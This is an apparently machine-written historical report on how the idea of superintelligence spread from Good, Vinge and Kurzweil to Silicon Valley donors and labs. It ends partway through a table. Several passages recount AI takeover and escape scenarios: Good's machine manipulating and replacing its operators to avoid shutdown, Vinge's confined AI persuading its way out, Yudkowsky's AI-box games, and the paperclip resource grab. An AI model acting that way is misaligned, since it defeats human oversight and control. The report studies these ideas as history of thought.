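# Superintelligence in Silicon Valley: how technology's wealthiest figures took up the idea, and what critics make of it

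## What superintelligence means and where the idea came from

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, most likely a machine, that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A few mathematicians and science-fiction writers took the possibility seriously in the middle of the twentieth century, but for decades not many others did. From about 2000 the idea gained a following among Silicon Valley's investors, founders and chief executives, some of whom now run companies whose stated aim is to build such a machine. By 2026 governments were using the word too. Critics dispute whether superintelligence is possible and why so many rich and powerful people find it plausible.

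### The terms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and whether it is a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. It excludes companies and the scientific community. Although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

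Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence words the definition slightly differently, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*). A chess program therefore doesn't qualify, however well it plays. Neither version includes a way to measure how far an intellect exceeds human performance. Scientific American's review of the book, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, calls it an "embarrassing fact" that we don't understand what we mean by "intelligence".

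Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a more modest idea than superintelligence: an AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Most writers treat AGI as the step before superintelligence, but they disagree about how long it would take to get from one to the other. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, contrasts a "hard takeoff", fast enough to rupture history, with a softer, slower transition. The hard takeoff depends on the conjecture that an AI able to improve AI would set off rapid, compounding gains, a process called an intelligence explosion or recursive self-improvement. Bostrom describes a scenario in which a "seed AI" repeatedly rewrites itself, faster each time, and reaches superintelligence within weeks or even hours.

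The singularity is the point after which people could no longer predict or control the changes that machines bring about. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend. Adherents worry about it because a system much smarter than its makers might be hard to correct once it is built.

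### Good's argument

No single person invented these ideas. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) starts in 1863 with the novelist Samuel Butler, who feared that machines would replace people as the dominant beings on Earth. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann observed that machines above a certain level of complexity could build machines more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

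The most widely quoted version of the idea comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any engineer and could design a machine better than itself. That successor would be a better designer still, so the process would repeat and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

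Good attached a condition to that conclusion, which is that the machine has to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He apparently didn't expect humans to work out the controls for themselves. The film-maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good often leave out this condition.

Good also had to answer an economic objection. B. V. Bowden, another computer pioneer, had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man, since having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that a human-level machine would not be worth the money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice as much. This guess about costs is important because, if it is right, superintelligence is only a small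 step beyond AGI.

Good's argument for an "explosion" has another gap. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements won't necessarily keep growing. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability and each later one adds half as much as the last (5, then 2.5, and so on), every machine is better than its parent, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each redesign instead adds a little more than the last, there is no ceiling. Good's premises fit either case. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is probably the best-known defender of Good's thesis, identifies the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue and concedes that very few people had tried to treat the thesis formally.

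Good wanted the machine built. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building it early, and he expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which fairly describes the systems that came half a century later. By 1970 he was more wary. Muehlhauser quotes him explaining that people could not simply switch off the power, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He advised watching the machine's "motivation", an early statement of the alignment problem.

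In 1998 Good went further in a biographical note for a computing award. By Barrat's account, nobody read the note out at the ceremony. Writing in the third person, Good said he suspected that the word "survival" in his old opening sentence should now be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines taking over. Nothing in the note, as Barrat gives it, retracts his prediction of an intelligence explosion, but he had changed his view of where it would lead.

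### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its popular name at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Good had thought such a machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. Vinge knew that enthusiasts had made such claims before, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

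He listed three routes to superintelligence besides a computer that "wakes up": large computer networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence might well be easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans.

Vinge also argued that once something smarter than us drives events, our models of the future stop working, much as an animal's experience doesn't help it understand human affairs. Novelists who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had noticed this first, as they ran into "an opaque wall across the future" that kept moving closer. Vinge credited von Neumann with an earlier use of the word "singularity", but thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress, while Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential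 to the idea.

He then disputed the idea that the machine would be "docile." Such a machine would no more be our tool, he wrote, than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought confining it would fail too. A person shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly would have a year to think for every half minute of theirs, and over several such years could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Building rules into the machine's mind would work no better, in his view, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival. Nor could governments prevent it with a ban, because the military and economic advantages are so large that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He named human extinction as one possible result, and perhaps not the worst.

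Vinge described what it would look like if his prediction failed, which is more than many later forecasters did. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers supposed, hardware might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Progress in chips would then level off, and no machine would ever wake up. His argument about competition is harder to test because he treats every pause as temporary.

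Much of the forecasting in these years relied on estimates of hardware speed, as in Bostrom's 1998 paper. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 5,000 synapses carrying around 100 signals a second at perhaps 5 bits a signal, which comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec, scaling up from the retina, estimated 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 reached 1.5 × 10¹². If speed doubled every twelve to eighteen months, machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom concluded that there was a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the twenty-first century. But fast hardware would not be intelligent without the right software, and his hope that neuroscience would soon provide it was a separate assumption. He also doubted that anyone could rely on the doubling trend for more than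 about fifteen years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil took this style of reasoning to a mass audience. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the singularity at around 2045, basing the date on the long exponential growth of computing. He said his critics missed this growth because people naturally think in straight lines. He described the singularity as a period of change so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life, including business models and death. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder whose "law" of steadily improving chips is the most famous of these growth curves, said he didn't expect the singularity ever to happen.

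"Singularity" now covers three ideas: Good's runaway improvement in machine design, Vinge's limit on prediction, and Kurzweil's rising curve of technological progress. A person can accept one without the others. Yudkowsky has written that the singularity he works on has "little to do with Moore's Law", and he advises readers to forget the word.

### The Extropians and a change of mind

Between Good's paper and Kurzweil's bestseller, the idea circulated mostly among hobbyists. The Extropians were a loose group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. They launched an email list in 1991. According to Muehlhauser, ideas later associated with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others first appeared there, in hundreds of discussions. Subscribers had agreed to keep the discussions from the early years private, so outsiders can't easily check who thought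 of what.

The surviving record suggests a small, argumentative circle. In September 1998 Vinge joined a debate on the list about whether humans could understand their successors at all. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) contains 15 messages from eight people, including the economist Robin Hanson, one or two novelists, and Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen.

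Yudkowsky never went to college. Two years earlier he had announced two web pages to the list, "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth". One of them, according to *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), contained the interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies and resources needed to get there and proposed an institution for the purpose. In July 2000 he and others founded it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

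Within months he had begun to doubt his assumption that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he traces the error to equating "right" with "universally compelling argument" without examining the idea, as if a moral truth must motivate any mind that understands it. Without that assumption, high intelligence guarantees nothing about a mind's goals. The Singularity Institute came to describe its task as making the consequences of an intelligence explosion "good rather than bad". It saw the danger as indifference, since a machine might put scarce resources that humans need to other uses.

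Yudkowsky's early messages are good evidence that he once wanted superintelligence to arrive quickly. The evidence for why he changed his mind is mainly his own account, in essays written years later, when he had a lesson to teach. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* presents his younger self as a case study in irrational belief, with chapter titles such as "My Childhood Death Spiral". Still, the account is so unflattering that he probably didn't invent it.

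### Who believes what

Yudkowsky has held three positions that critics often conflate. At seventeen he was an accelerationist, someone who wants superintelligence built fast. For some years after 2000 he was a builder, someone who wants it built with care. He is now an alarmist, someone who wants nobody to build it. Accelerationists, builders and alarmists are all adherents, because they believe superintelligence is possible and extremely important. Sceptics think it is impossible, remote or too vaguely defined to plan for.

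It is easy to confuse Yudkowsky's views with Kurzweil's. The science journalist John Horgan, who finds Yudkowsky's beliefs preposterous, admits in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil in a 2008 interview, which went badly as a result. The difference matters because criticisms of one man don't apply equally to the other. A charge of commercial self-interest is more plausible against someone selling AI than against someone who wants it banned. A longing to escape death also explains Kurzweil's beliefs better than those of Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill him.

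Not all adherents belong to the tech elite, meaning the founders, chief executives, major investors and wealthy donors of the technology industry. This definition excludes the industry's ordinary employees, most of the Extropians, and academic researchers, including Good and Vinge, who were professors. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel clearly does belong. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) identifies him as an early funder of Yudkowsky's institute under its later name.

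The adherents who need explaining are wealthy people like Thiel, who took up the idea decades after Good published his argument in 1965. The argument takes about a minute to read, but people can accept its conclusion and feel differently about it. Good and Yudkowsky each found it hopeful at first and later came to dread it. Perhaps the wealthy adherents followed the steps and couldn't find a mistake. Or perhaps the idea offered them something else, such as a faith, a flattering picture of their own importance, or a reason for others to give them money and authority. Both could be true of the same person. Accounts of superintelligence in Silicon Valley disagree about whether the argument itself or these other attractions mattered more.

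## How the idea reached investors and founders, 2000 to 2021

Investors and founders mostly came to superintelligence through people they knew. A small charity ran conferences on the subject, and Peter Thiel helped pay for them. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a London scientist, went to one to look for money and met Thiel. Hassabis's company, DeepMind, became Google's main AI laboratory. People from the same circle founded OpenAI and Anthropic, and both groups of founders thought somebody else was developing AI badly.

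### The Singularity Institute finds its donors

In its first years the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence had little to do with Silicon Valley's rich. Yudkowsky's co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, provided its early funding. The online chronology *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the institute's purpose from its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for a machine whose goals stay compatible with human interests however often it rewrites itself. He and a few others published design documents online and began developing a programming language for AI, which they cancelled in 2003.

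Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's claim that nobody could keep a superintelligence locked up. He played a confined AI and tried to persuade a volunteer "gatekeeper" to release him. He won both games he played in 2002 and another in 2005. He has kept the conversations private, so outsiders can't tell how he did it. Three games against people he knew from a mailing list are also weak evidence about machines.

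In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, and within a year it had gained Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Facebook's first outside investor, as a donor. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006 he matched other donations dollar for dollar, up to $100,000. In 2007 he provided half of a second matching fund of $400,000. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Its donor list, *Top Contributors*, puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000 and includes Thiel among past supporters, as he had given little or nothing in the five years before April 2026.

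The sum was small for Thiel but not for the institute, which in 2011 still worked out of four apartments in Berkeley. His money also helped start the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the institute ran from 2006 to 2012. Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Thiel spoke at the first one, at Stanford University, and Thiel spoke at three of the next six. The organizers also invited doubters, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Speakers from Intel and Google gave the event some respectability. Christopher Olah, who spoke in 2012, later co-founded Anthropic.

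Kurzweil also reached founders and executives through Singularity University, which he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded in 2008. It mainly offered short courses on fast-moving technologies, and its students heard more about Kurzweil's projections of accelerating progress than about Yudkowsky's warnings. In December 2012 Yudkowsky's institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, along with the "Singularity" name and web address. The institute kept its research and took its present name a month later.

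The other important early donor was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype and sold his shares in 2005. He came to the subject through Yudkowsky's writings, and has recalled being struck by the thought that the human brain would soon stop being the main shaper of the future. MIRI credits him with donating $1,631,447, including matching funds, slightly more than Thiel. He also helped to found two organizations that study threats to human survival, the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

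Thiel and Tallinn gave almost the same amount for different reasons. Thiel thought a singularity was desirable and worried that technology was moving too slowly, while Tallinn mostly feared where it was heading. The institute could take money from both because it promised to build a superintelligent machine and to make it safe.

### How DeepMind got its money

DeepMind's origins trace to the institute more clearly than those of any other company covered here. The connection starts with Shane Legg, a New Zealand researcher who had helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" when, as he later put it, using it would put you on the "lunatic fringe". In 2008 he finished a doctoral thesis in Switzerland titled "Machine Super Intelligence".

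Legg and his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, proposed the kind of measure that Bostrom's definition lacks. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which could be a chess game, a maze or anything else a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect to earn there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The agent's score is the sum of its weighted rewards across all environments. A chess program scores badly because it earns rewards in so few environments. Human intelligence has no special place on this scale, and a superintelligence is an agent that scores much higher than a human. Legg and Hutter had made the idea precise but not testable.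 Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment.

The Singularity Institute gave Legg a $10,000 prize for this work. In 2009, as a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, he met Hassabis, who was studying neuroscience. Hassabis had been one of the world's best junior chess players and had written a best-selling computer game as a teenager. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, said at a meeting in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis had turned down more than a million dollars, in today's money, to study computer science instead of staying in games. Mallaby said that Hassabis's first company, Elixir, tried to put early AI into games and did only moderately well because he asked more of his engineers than they could deliver.

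Mallaby thinks a talk Legg gave in 2009 "caused the foundation of DeepMind". He described the talk to the podcaster Tim Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. Legg predicted superintelligence by 2030, reasoning that algorithms, data and computers were all improving, and added that people might not be able to control it. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, Legg repeated the question and giggled. Mallaby calls the forecast "unbelievably spot on", which is premature because 2030 has not arrived. He may also overstate the talk's effect. Hassabis says he had been obsessed with AI since his teens, so Legg probably gave him a partner and a timetable more than a new ambition.

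They still needed an investor. The most likely candidate in Britain was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who saw the project as a search for "God's algorithm". So in 2010 Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Hassabis approached Thiel, another strong chess player, and talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight without mentioning his company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, heard the pitch, and invested $2 million for half of DeepMind. Mallaby considers this a very low price, but says Hassabis had no "plan B" because nobody else would back an AI company whose first product was at least ten years away. Tallinn also invested early and joined the board.

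Thiel's partners at Founders Fund eventually stopped investing in DeepMind because it had no product. By then Hassabis had met Elon Musk, whose rocket company Thiel had also backed. Musk said he was working on the most important project in the world, because a colony on Mars would save humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile AI could build its own rocket and follow him there. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to work on AI too. He later tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis turned him down, pointing out that Musk didn't own enough computers.

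Google's co-founder Larry Page, the son of an early AI researcher, was keen to buy DeepMind. To hurry Page along, Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, who said that AI was amazing and that he wanted to buy the company for Facebook. Hassabis then brought up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg thought those were amazing too, and Hassabis concluded that he wasn't serious. Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for £400 million ($658 million).

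The dialogue in these stories is probably neater than what people said. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length, and nearly every anecdote presents Hassabis as the cleverest person there. But the route from the Summit to Thiel, and from Thiel to Musk, doesn't depend on the exact wording. Without Thiel's $2 million, DeepMind might not have existed for Google to buy.

### Bostrom's book and its readers

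Before 2014, a person had to know somebody or spend a lot of time on obscure websites to come across the argument. That year, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* put it in bookshops. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, traces the book's origins. Bostrom joined the Extropian email list in 1996 and later set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from James Martin, a futurist who had grown rich in technology. There he began a book on every kind of existential risk. The chapter on AI kept growing until he moved it into a new file, and it became *Superintelligence*.

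*Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, was a much more careful treatment than readers could find on a mailing list. Bostrom argued that an AI project might get so far ahead of its rivals that it could impose its goals on the world, and that by default those goals would be disastrous for humanity. He hedged a good deal, writing that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong" and adding in an endnote that he didn't know which ones.

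Bostrom's book became a New York Times best-seller. Musk promoted it on Twitter, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates recommended it and said of people who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic, and in a second post he called for government regulation. Khatchadourian found that Bostrom had acquired "the status of a sage" among Silicon Valley's elite.

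AI researchers were mostly less impressed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Supporters thought such critics had missed the point. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University and later at OpenAI, complained in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) that newspaper articles kept "debunking" Bostrom by listing what current AI couldn't do, when Bostrom's claim was that safety might take decades of work, so people should start early. Brundage granted that Bostrom's book hardly settled whether an intelligence explosion would happen, but thought it had refuted the assumption that people could safely ignore the question.

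The investor Ian Hogarth read all of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on a flight to the United States and posted his notes for friends. They show what he took from the book, which an endorsement would not, and he is a useful example because he later led the British government's AI taskforce. *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* begins with a survey in which experts gave human-level machines a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Hogarth remarks that such experts are probably optimists. He finds Bostrom convincing on the intelligence explosion, the part of the book that other researchers disputed most.

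Much of what Hogarth picked out would interest people who work with companies. A lead in AI might turn into dominance, which reminded him of the growing concentration of power in the technology industry. Firms made up of machines might grow enormous, because dealings between machines would cost less than dealings between people. He also noted Bostrom's comparison between workers and horses. The United States had 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors took over their work. The number later recovered to 10 million, largely because people had become richer and enjoyed riding.

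Hogarth also saw the danger. He retold Bostrom's story of a machine that has to make 1,000 paperclips, makes them, and then takes over all the resources in the universe to check its count, because there is always some tiny chance that it has made only 999. He concluded that a company racing to be first would skip the slow testing that safety required, and he thought Facebook's old slogan, "Move fast and break things", was a bad motto for the job. His notes end with the question of how to share out the "immense economic windfall".

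An investor could therefore read the book both as a warning and as a description of the largest prize in business. If the first project to reach superintelligence might take control of everything, that is a reason both to fear the technology and to want to build it first.

### From Puerto Rico to OpenAI

Scientists' attitudes were changing too. In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, gathered colleagues at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term consequences of their work. Most were sceptical of the intelligence explosion. Bart Selman, who helped organize the panel, described the mood to Khatchadourian as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". The sceptics worried that transhumanists had created a false sense of urgency, and thought near-term problems deserved more attention.

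In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a closed meeting in Puerto Rico. The physicist Max Tegmark, who had founded the institute with Tallinn and others, hosted the meeting, and MIRI helped to organize it, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Tegmark said that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but many prominent researchers ended up signing an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk then pledged $10 million for research on AI safety, and academics who might once have laughed at the subject applied for grants. Brundage reports that $1.5 million of Musk's money went to a center led by Bostrom, whose existing institute was also helping to evaluate the proposals.

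Musk had meanwhile fallen out with his close friend Page, whose company now owned DeepMind. As Musk tells it, he warned Page at a party that machines might replace humanity, and Page replied that this would merely be the next stage of evolution and called him a "speciesist". Page has said little in public about the exchange. If Musk's version is right, the two men agreed that machines would surpass people but disagreed about whether people should mind.

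Mallaby traces OpenAI to this rivalry. In his telling at the Council on Foreign Relations, Musk had failed to buy DeepMind and needed a new plan, and Altman suggested starting a competitor. They would present Google as a profit-seeking company that couldn't be trusted with the technology, and offer a laboratory that shared its work with everyone. OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit, with $1 billion in pledges. Thiel was among the backers. Ilya Sutskever, one of the leading researchers on neural networks, left Google to become its chief scientist, although DeepMind's managers had tried hard to prevent it. (The founders' emails, which came out later in a lawsuit, belong with the evidence on what they believed.)

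Vinge's argument about bans helps explain how Altman could call superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015 and start building it that December. If somebody is bound to build it, a worried person may prefer to get there first. Anyone can make this argument about a rival. Musk and Altman made it about Google, and a group of OpenAI's own employees would soon make it about OpenAI.

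Mallaby says that every early AI laboratory began with people announcing that they mustn't destroy humanity. He had meant to be tactful about comparing his subjects to the makers of the atomic bomb, but they made the comparison themselves. Altman mentioned that he shared a birthday with Robert Oppenheimer. Hassabis said, in Mallaby's paraphrase, "We are the new Manhattan Project", and liked to point out that DeepMind's first office was next to the pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

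In those years the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Bostrom's strongest supporters, was telling AI researchers the same story about Szilard for a different purpose. Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and the next day Szilard thought of a way to produce it. Hassabis seems to have enjoyed the address, while Russell used the story to show that experts can be wrong about how much time they have.

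### Effective altruism and Anthropic

The next large donors came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. Many of its members hold that the far future matters most, a view called longtermism. Bostrom had made a calculation that supported this view. As Khatchadourian relates it, if there is a 1% chance that trillions of digital minds will one day thrive across the cosmos, then cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percent is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion people alive today. Bostrom's institute also shared offices in Oxford with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

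The biggest of these donors was Open Philanthropy, which MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes as a joint initiative with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, had published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012, recommending against donations to it. Open Philanthropy did not make its first general grant to MIRI, of $500,000, until 2016. It gave $3.75 million in 2017, then a two-year grant that it lists as $2,652,500, and then $7.7 million over two years in 2020.

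The totals on MIRI's donor list, as of April 2026, show how far this money outgrew Thiel's:

| Donor | Total given to MIRI | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | Effective-altruist funder, chiefly Moskovitz and Tuna's money |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | Co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,372,000 | Grant-making fund, largely Tallinn's money |
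| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 | Co-developer of Skype |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | Thiel's private foundation |
| Alameda Research | $132,226 | Trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried |

Open Philanthropy alone gave nearly ten times as much as Thiel. The figure listed for Tallinn understates his giving, since he is also the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main source of money. Bankman-Fried was the movement's most famous donor until his conviction for fraud. Press reports say Tallinn lent Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda, about $100 million and called most of it back in 2018.

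Anthropic came out of the same circle. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't paying enough attention to safety, and in May 2021 they announced a first funding round of $124 million. Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz took part. Tallinn had now funded both the institute that warned about superintelligence and two of the companies trying to build it. He was uneasy about this. In 2023 he said that a safety-focused company was a good thing but "on the other hand, this is proliferation", and that he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such work. His Anthropic shares have since made him a multibillionaire.

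In the report's terms, Tallinn is an alarmist who financed builders. He presumably hoped to make them more careful, and his seat on DeepMind's board at least let him hear what the company was doing. But by 2021, the worry that somebody might build superintelligence recklessly had helped create three well-funded laboratories that were trying to build it and competing with each other.

### The novels

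Many of these men also say that science fiction shaped how they picture the future, and they often name Iain M. Banks, a Scottish novelist who died in 2013. Banks wrote a series about the Culture, a galactic civilization without money or compulsory work. Machine intelligences called Minds run it. They are as far above humans as humans are above ants, but they are mostly kind, and people spend their long lives on games, travel and love affairs.

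*The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects evidence of technology leaders' interest in Banks. Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist" of the kind Banks described, named SpaceX craft after Banks's spaceships, and named his family office after the Culture novel *Excession*. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when Amazon planned a television version of the series. Hassabis considers the Culture books "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club in 2015, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited it in a 2024 essay to argue that the Culture's values are a winning strategy.

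The evidence that Altman likes Banks is weaker. The article's abstract lists him among those who have said they like Banks's work, but the body cites only commentators who see a resemblance between the Culture and OpenAI's vision. Thiel prefers Asimov, Heinlein, Neal Stephenson and Tolkien, and Bostrom doesn't like science fiction.

Banks was a socialist who detested the super-rich, so he is an odd favorite for billionaires. Some critics think they have simply misread him. A more interesting explanation, from Boucher and McAvan, is that the novels are ambivalent. The Culture has no bosses and no poverty, but its citizens have handed the important decisions to machines called Minds, and a secret service called Special Circumstances does ugly things abroad for good ends. A reader who expects to build the Minds can find the novels reassuring, both about how the future turns out and about the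 ugly things done along the way.

They don't claim that Banks's novels made anyone start a company, and the dates wouldn't support that claim. Most of the statements they collect come from 2015 or later, after Hassabis had sold DeepMind and Musk had become alarmed about AI. Hassabis calls the novels "formative", which suggests an earlier influence, but people's accounts of what formed them are unreliable. The novels probably influenced how founders talked about superintelligence more than their decisions to start companies. Bostrom's book describes many ways a superintelligence could go wrong, but offers little to anyone who wants to describe pleasant, ordinary life after it goes right.

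### How much the links explain

Personal links explain a good deal about the early years. Hardly anyone in 2010 would fund a company to build general intelligence, and Hassabis found an investor at a conference for people who already took the idea seriously. He seems unlikely to have raised the money by an ordinary route. In London, a self-described venture capitalist had once responded to one of his business pitches by buying him too many drinks and offering him a job as a currency trader.

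It is less clear what Thiel's investment shows about his beliefs. He bought half of DeepMind for $2 million, which values the whole company at about $4 million, and Google paid about 165 times that. Ignoring the dilution of his shares by later investors, an investor who foresaw that price would have needed only a 1 in 165 chance of success to break even on average. Venture capitalists often make such bets without believing in any particular one. Donations are better evidence of belief, because they have no financial return. But Thiel gave to many unusual causes, so his donations to MIRI are weak evidence that Silicon Valley more widely was taking up the idea. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to research on ageing, more than twice what he ever gave to MIRI, and by 2011 he had reportedly given $1.25 million to a project for floating cities.

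Tracing the story backwards from companies that succeeded can also mislead. MIRI has had 4,813 contributors, and very few of them founded or financed an AI laboratory. Many people attended the Summits and left unconvinced. Anyone who starts from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and looks for connections will find them, partly because rich technologists in the Bay Area nearly all know one another. Thiel sat on Facebook's board for years, for example, yet Zuckerberg seemed about as interested in 3D printing as in AI at that dinner.

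The biggest rival explanation is that the machines got better. From about 2010, large collections of data and cheap video-game processors made an old technique, the neural network, work far better. Google's network reached an error rate of 4.8% on a standard test of recognizing photographs, compared with about 5% for people. In October 2014, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said a machine that could describe what was in a picture would require another cycle of basic research, perhaps twenty years, but Google announced one a month later.

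This happened between the Asilomar meeting, where researchers dismissed the intelligence explosion, and the Puerto Rico meeting, where many of them were willing to discuss it. Bostrom's book appeared in the same period, so it is hard to tell from the timing how much of the change was due to his argument and how much to the technology. But Bostrom had been making much the same argument since the 1990s to an audience made up mainly of transhumanists, and Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller had not led large companies to rush to hire AI researchers either. It seems that people outside that circle would not act on the argument until neural networks worked.

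Google would very probably have spent heavily on neural networks even if Yudkowsky had never founded his institute, because the networks improved products it already sold. The institute and its donors had more influence on what the builders thought they were building. Commercial uses such as photo search gave companies no obvious reason to theorize about human extinction, but a DeepMind co-founder had written his thesis on superintelligence, and the company's first large investor had been paying for conferences on the subject since 2006.

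## From company goal to government vocabulary, 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the heads of AI companies still discussed superintelligence mostly with donors, colleagues and readers of their blogs. Within four years they had put the word into public statements and the names of companies and departments. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States government to use it for all artificial intelligence. In official use, the word could then refer to either a machine that might end human control or a chatbot that helps people find a government service.

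The table lists the main uses of the word in order, with related claims about extinction and the singularity.

| Date | Speaker | Phrase used | What it was taken to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute and signatories | "nonhuman minds" | A reason to pause the training of larger systems for six months |
| May 2023 | Heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, among others | "the risk of extinction from AI" | A danger comparable to pandemics and nuclear war |
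| June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever's new company | "one goal and one product" | A firm that would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" | An aim beyond AGI |
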